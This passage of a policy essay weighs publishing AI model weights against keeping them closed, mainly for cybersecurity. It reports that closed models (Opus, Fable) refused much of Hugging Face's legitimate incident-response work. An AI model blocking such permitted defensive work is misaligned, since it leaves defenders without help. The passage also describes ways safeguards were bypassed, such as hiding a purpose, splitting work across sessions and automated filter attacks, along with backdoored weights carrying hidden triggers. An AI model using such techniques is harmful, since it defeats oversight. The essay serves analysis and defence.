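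Supporters of transparency were right that an outsider would find a flaw, but their argument also depends on somebody fixing it. Moonshot could retrain its next model, but people who preferred the old one could keep using their unrepaired copies. A researcher could have tried much the same trick on a closed model, and its developer could then have changed the running system. For this kind of flaw, publishing the weights adds little to what outsiders can find and makes the repair less effective.

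### How closed safeguards perform under attack

Safeguards on closed models also fail. In an experiment Anthropic published in early 2025, attempts to trick an unprotected version of Claude succeeded 86% of the time. With filters on requests and answers, the rate fell to 4.4%. The filters slightly increased refusals of harmless requests and added about 24% to the cost of running the model, an ongoing expense. A version Anthropic described in January 2026 added only about 1%.

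A low success rate is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. But the filters would block about 48 of the 50, which would give the provider a reason to investigate the account. If the attacker ran a published model on a private machine, nobody else would see the failed attempts.

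The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested. Bypassing them was getting harder, however. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find a method that worked across many biological requests rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. An expert with a day available could still succeed, but seven hours of attempts give the provider many more chances to detect them.

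Anthropic's threat report describes safeguard failures in real use. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets by hiding its purpose and dividing the work between sessions. The safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, before Anthropic banned its accounts.

Safeguards on closed models are imperfect, but they make misuse slower and riskier for the user. Refusals trained into published models are much less effective, because one person can remove them and share the altered model with everyone. Filtering training data may narrow this gap for some kinds of knowledge.

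### Secret filters, outside testers and rewards

Developers seldom publish exactly how their filters work, but determined attackers try to find out. According to Anthropic, one Chinese AI developer that wanted to copy Claude's private reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the developer used the successful ones in a larger campaign. In February 2026 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute described an automated attack that required no information about a filter except whether it had blocked each request. The attack got past filters from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

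The automated attack also triggered a very large number of blocks while it was learning. A provider that looked for such patterns across accounts could stop the attack before it succeeded. Secrecy is a sensible extra layer of protection when it forces attackers to experiment where the provider can see them, but only if the provider monitors what they do.

Developers can also get outside help without publishing how their filters work. Anthropic has let British and American government testers use versions of its models with some protections switched off and see the scores its classifiers gave to requests. The testers found a general method of getting past the safeguards, and Anthropic said it redesigned part of the system in response instead of just blocking that method. Such access gives a few skilled people much of the benefit of openness, but the developer chooses the testers and often decides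 how much the public learns.

Rewards for reporting flaws, known as bug bounties, bring in more people to test a model's safeguards. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a single method for getting answers to ten forbidden questions past an early version of its filters. About 180 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded, although that version also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public challenge against a more usable version. Within a week, four of the 339 participants had completed all eight levels, and one of them had found a method that worked on every question.

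The two results show how much a test depends on the version tested and on who takes part. A bounty can also attract people who would otherwise not bother to look for flaws, and the owners of neglected open-source software have often lacked that help. A bounty is less useful if the reward is small compared with what a criminal would pay, or if the rules prevent testers from publishing flaws that the developer does not fix.

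Open-weight developers can pay for testing as well. OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new flaws in the smaller version of gpt-oss. Because the testers had the weights, they could try attacks that a closed service would not permit. But OpenAI could use their findings only to improve later models and warn people already using this one.

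## What access to weights gives defenders and users

Investigating a cyberattack means handling the attacker's commands and malware, so a filter that stops attackers can also stop investigators. Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into its systems during an OpenAI test of their hacking ability. Supporters of open weights often cite how Hugging Face's staff responded.

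### The Hugging Face investigation

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the intrusion to 9–13 July. Hugging Face staff wanted AI agents to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. They first tried closed models through commercial services, but the providers' filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused a large part of the work.

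The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released about a month earlier, and ran it on their own machines. They finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days, and kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials it referred to inside the company.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks argued that the guardrails had harmed defence. He said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The figure is Sacks's own, and he was campaigning against limits on American models.

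The case shows that a defender with a capable model on its own machines can do urgent work that a hosted service blocks. It is poor evidence about whether open or closed models are more dangerous. Closed models carried out the intrusion, so it did not rely on published weights. OpenAI had also reduced the models' refusals and left its usual filters off for the test, so the intrusion provides little evidence of how well those safeguards work. Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

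Vetted access to a closed model might have met the same need. OpenAI and Anthropic already relaxed some filters for approved security staff, and OpenAI (2026) admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the attack. But a company has to join before it needs the help. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave a target of seven business days for answering applications, which is longer than the whole intrusion lasted. An open model also takes preparation, and Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and check one before an incident.

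### Restricted access for selected defenders

Anthropic began its main programme for defenders, Project Glasswing, in April 2026. It offered Claude Mythos Preview to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits (*Claude Project Glasswing*).

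In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. But in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools. Even if that number were only 200,000, the programme would have reached about one in a thousand of them.

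Organisations outside the programme spent two months lobbying to get in, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Security companies compete partly on their tools, so a developer that chooses which companies get the best model also influences which ones win customers. Axios pointed out that selective access lets developers earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone.

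Both developers have since widened access and divided it into tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic: Defense Access** | Organisations, and individuals such as independent researchers and open-source maintainers | Anthropic must be able to confirm who they are and what they do |
| **Anthropic: Red Team Access** | Organisations | No individuals |
| **Anthropic: Specialized Access** | Organisations that Anthropic reviews together with the US government | No individuals; Glasswing partners move to this tier without a new review |
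| **OpenAI: Daybreak Blue** | Adults, companies and governments | Ordinary safeguards stay on for the newest models |
| **OpenAI: Daybreak Red** | Organisations | Individuals cannot apply; the strongest specialised model needs separate approval |

Anthropic's lowest tier already seems to cover what Hugging Face needed. Interact Software's *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to strengthen enterprise intranet security* (2026) lists malware analysis and incident response among the permitted uses. Interact makes internal websites for companies, so Anthropic now also admits companies that don't operate critical systems.

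Anthropic may still turn away an organisation because its main business is not defence, or because a government could force the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. However, The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* cites a June Financial Times report that Anthropic engineers were helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations.

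Small defenders are the hardest group to reach. A rural water company may have no one to apply for access, let alone act on the results. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for water utilities, local governments, community banks and similar organisations, to be used within about six months. OpenAI had already approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. Outside specialists can also use the models on a small customer's behalf, which may help more than giving the customer direct access.

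An approved defender still depends on the supplier's judgement. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access, and OpenAI warns that even a purchase does not guarantee access. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that publishing the weights stops suppliers from excluding people unfairly, but also from excluding attackers.

### When a fix can keep up

In early 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Many critics responded with arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish a flaw once the vendor has had time to fix it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether those arguments carry over to AI. They used "offence-defence balance" to mean how much a piece of knowledge helps attackers relative to defenders.

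Attackers gain from a publication only if they can use it and could not have got the same thing elsewhere. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that the people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply what they read but not to discover it. For model weights, these are people who can run a model but cannot afford to train one. A leading intelligence agency may gain little, while a criminal group with a few good programmers may gain a lot.

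Defenders gain from publication if they learn something new from it, an effective fix exists, someone has the resources to make the fix, and the fix reaches the people at risk. Software often meets these conditions. A programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically.

Locks cannot be patched remotely, as software can. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Shevlane and Dafoe attribute the dispute to the fact that flaws in locks cost more to fix than flaws in software.

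AI can also exploit habits that people have good reason to keep. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. A company can tell its staff to stop trusting familiar voices, but that makes ordinary work harder, and software that checks every call would be expensive and raise false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not count the other benefits of publication, and they wrote before AI systems could find software flaws in bulk.

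### Patches and vaccines

Even in software, repairs take time. Suppose a newly released model lets attackers and defenders find the same flaw on the same day. Attackers need five days to exploit it, and a browser maker needs 20 days to repair its users' copies, so those users are in danger for 15 days. A hospital that takes 90 days to update its machines is in danger for 85. If defenders had the model 30 days before attackers did, the browser's users would never be in danger from the flaw, but the hospital would still be in danger for 55 days.

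Glasswing was meant to provide such a head start. Its results suggest that finding flaws is no longer the slow part. Some participants reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Anthropic did not say how serious the flaws were or how many the participants had repaired.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports a separate count from Anthropic's public records, examined by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. As of early November, only 217 of 37,966 reported finds, or about 0.6%, had a public fix. The true number of repairs must be higher, since Mozilla alone fixed more than that in one version of Firefox. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, checked 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 did not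 describe a vulnerability.

Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Publishing the weights would not remove this bottleneck. An open model could help many more people draft and test patches, but it could also lead them to send maintainers more bad reports. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) similarly argues that a cheaper model that raises more false alarms can make the whole process more expensive, because people have to check the results.

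Biological threats are harder still to defend against. Amodei warned that defence against a weaponised virus would take years, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. Regulators authorised the first of those vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, so his estimate makes sense only if it includes manufacturing and delivery. For some viruses, there may be no vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe gave the example of HIV, which still has none after decades of research.

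Other defences can work sooner. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply dangerous sequences, and hospitals can improve their ventilation before anyone knows which virus they will face. An attacker also needs laboratory skills that a model cannot fully replace. Still, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study which found that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

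The case for publishing weights also depends on how many people need the model for defence. A developer could plausibly vet the laboratories that design vaccines and give them access without publishing the weights, but it would struggle to vet everyone who maintains software. The case for publication is therefore weaker in biology than in software, because fixes take longer and restricted access can reach a larger share of the people who would make them.

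### Whether an attacker needs only one gap

People who expect AI to favour attackers often point out that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close them all. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes this argument against open release and cites early polling of experts, many of whom thought offence might have the advantage in the short term.

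The argument is strongest when defenders leave many flaws unrepaired. Suppose a system has 20 usable flaws and its owner has a 90% chance of fixing each one. The owner then has about a 12% chance of fixing all 20. If a better tool raises the chance of fixing each flaw to 99%, the chance of fixing them all rises to about 82%. An attacker still needs only one flaw, but usually none will remain. This assumes that the chances are independent and that nobody adds new flaws, which is optimistic for a busy software company.

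A real intruder also usually needs several successful steps after getting in. Most of the 17,600 actions that the OpenAI models took against Hugging Face failed, and each failure gave the company another chance to detect them through its monitoring. Defenders who monitor their systems can therefore survive a gap they missed if they respond quickly.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) compared attack and defence in contests where AI agents attacked each other's systems and defended their own. It found no statistically significant difference between the two when a defence counted as successful only if it kept the service running. The contests show that an advantage for attackers is not inevitable, but they do not prove that attack and defence were equal, and they left out the months that a hospital may take to install a patch.

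The best argument against broad access is that it adds most for people whom a developer would refuse or never hear from. Large, easily identified defenders can already get equally strong closed models through vetting. The people who gain most from published weights include criminals as well as honest users, such as a clinic's only technician. The criminals can start attacking at once, while the technician has to test each repair without interrupting patients' care. If the release turns out badly, nobody can recall the weights. This argument does not depend on the claim that an attacker needs only one gap.

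*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) suggests testing this argument by measuring how long honest defenders need to find a legal substitute for a withheld model, how long they take to turn access into working protection, and how much harm would come from attackers who could not act without an easy public download. If attackers can already get a similar model and honest users can't, withholding weights mostly delays the honest users. The Hugging Face case is one example of such a delay, but it is not a controlled comparison, because the two sides worked under very different conditions.

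### Running a model in house

A user may want the weights even when no one is attacking, so that it can keep sensitive data on its own machines. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, received access to Mythos in late 2026 but tested it only on small datasets. An official told The Indian Express that the agency did not want to put large amounts of sensitive government data on a third party's servers. It could have scanned much more with a model on its own machines, if a good enough one was available.

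Vetted access can make this problem worse. Anthropic normally requires participants in its verification programme to let it retain their data to look for misuse, though some customers are exempt and it plans to let others store the data in cloud systems they control. OpenAI's approval does not by default exempt participants from data retention. Defenders investigating a breach may therefore have to give an outside company a detailed account of their own weaknesses.

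A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer withdraws it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had announced three days earlier, because officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Access had returned by mid-July, when Hugging Face's staff tried Fable. A month is a long time for a security team to be without a tool it depends on, although Anthropic's other models stayed available.

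A company that runs its own model avoids the provider's fees but has to pay for hardware, engineers, maintenance and testing. Many companies can afford to run only smaller models, which are usually less capable than the best hosted ones. Some may do best using both, such as a local model to search private code for possible flaws and a hosted model for harder questions that reveal nothing sensitive.

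Users who run a model themselves also have to secure the installation. Ollama is a popular program for running open-weight models, and by default only the computer it runs on can reach them. An owner can expose the model to the whole internet by changing one setting, according to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,000 exposed installations. Nearly half could use tools, for example to run code or retrieve data, so a stranger might be able to do more than make them produce text. The researchers did not count break-ins, and some owners may have exposed their installations on purpose.

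Professional operators also make mistakes, and one mistake at a large provider can expose many customers who did nothing wrong. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. But OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the bug for everyone, whereas the owners of 175,000 separate installations would each have to correct their own settings.

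### Tampered downloads

Someone who downloads a model has to trust the file. In 2026 attackers put a fake version of an OpenAI privacy tool on Hugging Face. For about 18 hours, anyone who loaded it also ran a program that stole browser logins, passwords and the recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets. The security company HiddenLayer found six similar uploads under another account, some imitating well-known models. Hugging Face disabled the uploads after researchers reported them.

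The malicious part was ordinary software that came with the supposed model. Careful users can avoid most such attacks by downloading only from the developer's verified account, not running code that comes with the weights, and comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the one the developer published. These checks take a few minutes, but users have to know about them.

Changes to the weights themselves are harder to spot. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security altered an open model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but otherwise behaved almost normally. It uploaded the model under a name one letter away from that of EleutherAI, the original developer. A fingerprint would have exposed that copy, but it cannot help if the original developer, or someone who sabotaged its training, added the hidden behaviour. Testing may not reveal the behaviour either, because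 the user may never try the question that triggers it. Customers of a closed model face the same danger and have fewer ways to look for it.

### Many customers, one supplier

Having millions of customers rely on a few closed models creates a concentration risk, because one theft, outage or government order can affect them all. Central updates can also spread a mistake to everyone at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide.

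A customer can reduce this risk by arranging access to several closed providers, but those providers may fail in the same way. If they all adopt similar filters, for instance, an investigator blocked by one may also be blocked by the others. An open-weight model is a better backup in that case because it runs under different rules and on different machines.

Open models can also concentrate risk. If thousands of companies download the same popular model, they all get the same hidden weaknesses. Many also rely on the same source, Hugging Face. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruders in July had altered any public models, but an attacker with the same access and worse intentions might have tried to replace a popular file with a tampered one. People who already had a copy would have been safe from the swap, as would anyone who checked the new file's fingerprint against one published elsewhere.

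## Weighing publication against guarded secrecy

A developer whose new frontier model is very good at finding software flaws can publish the weights or keep them on guarded servers. If it publishes, anyone with enough hardware, including spies and criminals who might otherwise have tried to steal the model, can get it that day and keep it permanently. Guarding the weights may not prevent theft, but the thief has to be capable and may succeed only after the model has started to become outdated.

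Closed weights might never leak, and a leak might not put the model in the same hands as publication would. Some people overlook this when they argue that developers may as well publish because a leak is inevitable. But even if nobody steals the weights, secrecy is useful only for a limited time, because other developers will eventually publish a model that is as good. The value of secrecy depends on what a release would add today and how long rivals take to catch up.

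### What a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that already posed by closed models and older tools such as web search. Showing that an open-weight model can write a convincing scam email does not establish marginal risk, because criminals could already write one themselves or ask a closed model.

Their framework has six steps. Suppose a developer worries that criminals will use its model to break into hospitals and demand a ransom.

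1. The developer identifies the threat: who would attack, whom they would attack, and how the model would help. "Cyberattacks" is too vague, since a model might help a gang find flaws but not help it collect a ransom.
2. It estimates the existing risk, which here means how often gangs already break into hospitals with the tools they have.
3. It examines existing defences, such as backups, network monitoring and the police.
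4. It looks for evidence of added risk by comparing what gangs could do with the new model and what they could do without it.
5. It asks how easily defenders could adapt. Hospitals might be able to patch the flaws the model finds, but perhaps not for months.
6. It states its uncertainties and assumptions, so that someone who disagrees can see where.

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation and biological weapons, and found that most studies did not clearly assess the added risk. Researchers often disagreed because they had covered different steps in assessing that risk. For example, one might show that a model helps attackers, and another that existing defences would stop the attack.

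In early 2024 they considered the added risk low in automated searches for software flaws, but expected it to change as models and defences improved. That judgement now looks out of date, since AI systems have found many flaws that experts had missed for decades.

The framework also has the awkward consequence that weak filters at closed companies make open release look safer, because a published model adds less risk when closed models are already easy to misuse.

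### When small steps add up

Wallace and colleagues' warning about a series of small steps applies to any judgement based on marginal risk. Each release adds to what people can already do, so the developer of the next model compares it with a higher baseline. If every new model were 5% more dangerous than the best one already public, 14 releases would nearly double the danger.

Scores from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, illustrate the pattern. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many tests of general ability, which is only a rough guide to danger. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, scored 146.5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April. The margins of error overlap, so a developer could have described either step as small. But the total rise was about 5 points in under five months, while the gap between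 GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 was about 8.

A developer can argue that withholding its model achieves nothing if people can already download an equally good one. This is a good argument for a single developer, but a government setting rules for all developers can consider the combined effect of their releases. It could compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do in 2024, or set an absolute limit on dangerous abilities. However, an absolute limit might stop a developer from publishing a model whose equal is already public, which would deprive honest users of some benefit and make hardly anyone safer.

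### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI estimates that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by an average of four months. Its previous estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This method favors the open model because it counts differences that aren't significant as ties. When the open model's estimated score had to be higher, the average gap for 2026 was six months.

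The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the long attack it got as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI had found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It considered the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests, and the networks had no active defenders.

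There are three newer estimates of the gap between open and closed models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an Epoch AI index of hacking ability to estimate how far GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, trails closed models. Mozilla estimated the gap from the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its result is close to Epoch AI's. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the scores of the leading open ones.

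| Source | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Completing long tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months for the best Chinese model; 6 for the best American one |

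Four months is therefore still a reasonable round figure for general ability, but the gap varies a lot between models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. Barry's estimate of the gap for hacking is larger than AISI's, but the two used different tests, so the difference does not show that the gap is growing.

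A model can also be much closer to the frontier in general ability than in a dangerous skill. Raschka put Kimi K3 at 95 days behind the frontier when it was released. But CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The leading American models averaged about 76%, The Decoder reported.

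The estimates may also be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public tests. Closed developers keep some of their strongest models private, so outsiders can't include them in the comparison.

### How secrecy wears out

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, by having it practise on cybersecurity tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It did not need to steal Claude Mythos Preview. Guarding a model cannot stop a competitor from developing its own, and news that something is possible may encourage others to try.

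Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos in April as a head start. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer Z.ai, wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar abilities had arrived. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag puts GLM-5.3, released in August, somewhat further behind, at the level of models from early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Either way, the head start lasted months rather than years.

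The largest models need expensive hardware, so publication does not immediately let everyone use them. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla listed a setup with at least 64 AI chips for serving it. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open-weight model able to fit on one server was 10 points behind the leading model on a widely used index, and the best on a single chip was 23 points behind. A criminal gang could rent the machines, but the supplier might notice the gang.

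This obstacle also shrinks with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. An ability might therefore reach organisations with server clusters after four months and people with powerful home computers some months later.

Defenders can also reveal a flaw by fixing it, because when a programmer publishes a repair to open-source code, anyone can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A developer that shares a closed model with defenders may therefore help attackers indirectly, unless repairs reach users quickly.

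### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation weakens secrecy without a break-in. A competitor trains its own model on the answers that any customer gets, so guarding the weights does not stop it.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude this way. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, with over 13 million attributed to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three immediately answered reporters' requests for comment. Anthropic said it had identified them from IP addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders could not check who was behind the accounts.

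The number of exchanges also does not measure how much ability passed to the new models. A few thousand well-chosen answers might teach more than a million repetitive ones, and all three companies had capable researchers and did their own training. But all three publish their weights, so if the allegations are true, anyone can download some of the ability that Anthropic spent money to keep closed.

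The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was weak at hacking compared with the leading American models. This would make sense if closed models refused many of the questions needed to copy them, or if only vetted customers could use the strongest ones. Filters and restricted access may then protect a particular skill from copying even when they cannot protect the model's general ability. But a developer can still train the missing skill on its own, as GLM-5.3 shows.

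Selling access to a closed model exposes it to copying. A company with more customers has more revenue to spend on security, but it also produces more answers for rivals to collect and has more accounts among which they can hide. It can check customers' identities, look for coordinated accounts and hide the model's reasoning, but each measure can inconvenience honest customers.

### The chance of theft before parity

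Suppose a closed developer has a 10% chance each year of having a model's weights stolen, and someone else will publish an equally good model in four months. The chance of avoiding theft for a full year is 0.9. If the risk is constant, the chance of avoiding it for four months is the cube root of 0.9, or about 0.965, so the chance of theft before the other model is published is about 3.5%. If the yearly chance is 50%, it is about 21%.

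| Yearly chance of theft | Parity in 2 months | Parity in 4 months | Parity in 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 1.7% | 3.5% | 6% |
| **50%** | 11% | 21% | 33% |

The yearly figures are illustrations, because nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies has the information to estimate them well. The risk probably also varies over time, since a thief has the most reason to steal the model when it is new.

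A theft would also, on average, come about halfway through the four months. Counting the cases without a theft as zero days, a would-be thief gets an average of about 2 days of use before parity if the yearly chance of theft is 10%, and about 13 days if it is 50%. Publication gives the would-be thief and everyone else about 120 days.

The damage done in that time is what matters. The next table uses made-up figures, in millions of dollars. The first three columns of numbers show the monthly damage a thief would do with the model, the extra damage other attackers would do if they could download it, and the damage honest people would prevent if they could download it. The last three show totals over the four months.

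| | Thief | Other attackers | Prevented | Published | Guarded, 10% risk | Guarded, 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Criminals gain most** | 10 | 50 | 20 | 160 | 0.7 | 4 |
| **A hostile state gains most** | 100 | 10 | 20 | 360 | 7 | 43 |
| **Defenders gain most** | 10 | 20 | 50 | 80 saved | 0.7 | 4 |

A more dangerous thief weakens the case for publication, because publishing the model guarantees that the thief gets it. Fear of theft is a reason to publish only if honest people could use their copies to prevent more damage than all the attackers would cause with theirs. This is plausible for a model that mainly helps repair software, but much less plausible for one that helps people make a virus.

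The figures for a guarded model assume that the thief keeps the copy private. If an activist posted it online, other attackers and defenders would get it too. In the case where criminals gain most, the expected damage at a 10% yearly risk would rise from $0.7 million to nearly $3 million, still far below the $160 million from publication. The table also leaves out misuse by customers of the hosted model, which would add to the damage from guarding. Vetted defenders may already have access to a guarded model, so the "prevented" column should count only people the developer would turn away or never reach.

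### What defenders do with the months

Keeping a model closed delays the danger from wide access. Whether it also reduces that danger depends on what defenders do before an equivalent model becomes public.

Suppose the model can find 1,000 flaws in software that hospitals use, and the developer gives it to the software's maintainers. If they repair 5% of the remaining flaws each month, they will have fixed about 185 after four months, and attackers who download an equivalent model can look for the other 815. If they repair 20% a month, they will have fixed about 590 after four months, but only 360 after two.

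Project Glasswing's record suggests that repairs can be slow even when defenders have the best tools. Delaying publication still has some value if nobody repairs anything, because attackers go months without the model. However, the delay also withholds the model from any maintainers the developer has overlooked.

### The lag depends on what developers do

The calculation wrongly treats the four-month lag as independent of the developer's decision. The lag exists partly because frontier developers do not publish their best models. If the company with the leading model published it, the lag would fall to zero that day.

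A developer may reason that publishing will add only four months of danger, since an equivalent model is on its way. If every frontier developer acted on this reasoning, defenders would lose those four months with every model. Rivals could also study, fine-tune and distil the published weights more easily than a hosted model, so the next open-weight model might arrive sooner and be stronger. The argument is more useful to one developer that expects the others to carry on as before than to a government writing a rule for all of them.

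If closed developers blocked most distillation, open-weight models might trail by seven months instead of four. Defenders would have more time to prepare, but thieves would also have more time to steal the weights before open models caught up, and the chance of that would rise to 6% or 33% in the illustration. Strong weight security is therefore more valuable when secrecy lasts longer.

### What each release policy assumes

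In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, recommended against restricting the open-weight models then available. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. The signatories of the July 2026 letter similarly wanted protections to respond to demonstrated harms.

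This policy works if harm appears early, if investigators can trace it to a published model, and if the first serious case is small enough to learn from. Tracing is difficult when the attacker uses a private machine, and any restriction would come after people had copied the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warned that waiting for clear evidence could be a serious mistake. But predictions of harm can be wrong. After seeing no strong evidence of misuse, OpenAI published the version of GPT-2 it had withheld nine months earlier.

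Özcan and colleagues proposed tiers instead. Developers could publish models that tests show are low-risk, while the most dangerous ones would stay restricted until someone had shown credible ways to reduce the danger. This avoids treating a small language model like one that can attack a bank. It also assumes that testers can estimate what a determined attacker will do with the weights, including after hostile fine-tuning, and that someone other than the developer can check the result. A tier system also needs wide agreement because, as Özcan and colleagues pointed out, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

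Amodei proposes mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models. Testing open and closed models alike would prevent a developer from escaping scrutiny because it does not publish its weights. But a published model should have to pass by a wider margin of safety, because its developer cannot correct a weakness that testers missed. Mandatory tests in one country do not bind a developer in another, though the government could restrict local companies that host or sell the foreign model.

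A developer can also publish in stages. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have access to advanced defensive tools, instead of a few closed companies controlling them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their models that are best at exploiting flaws.

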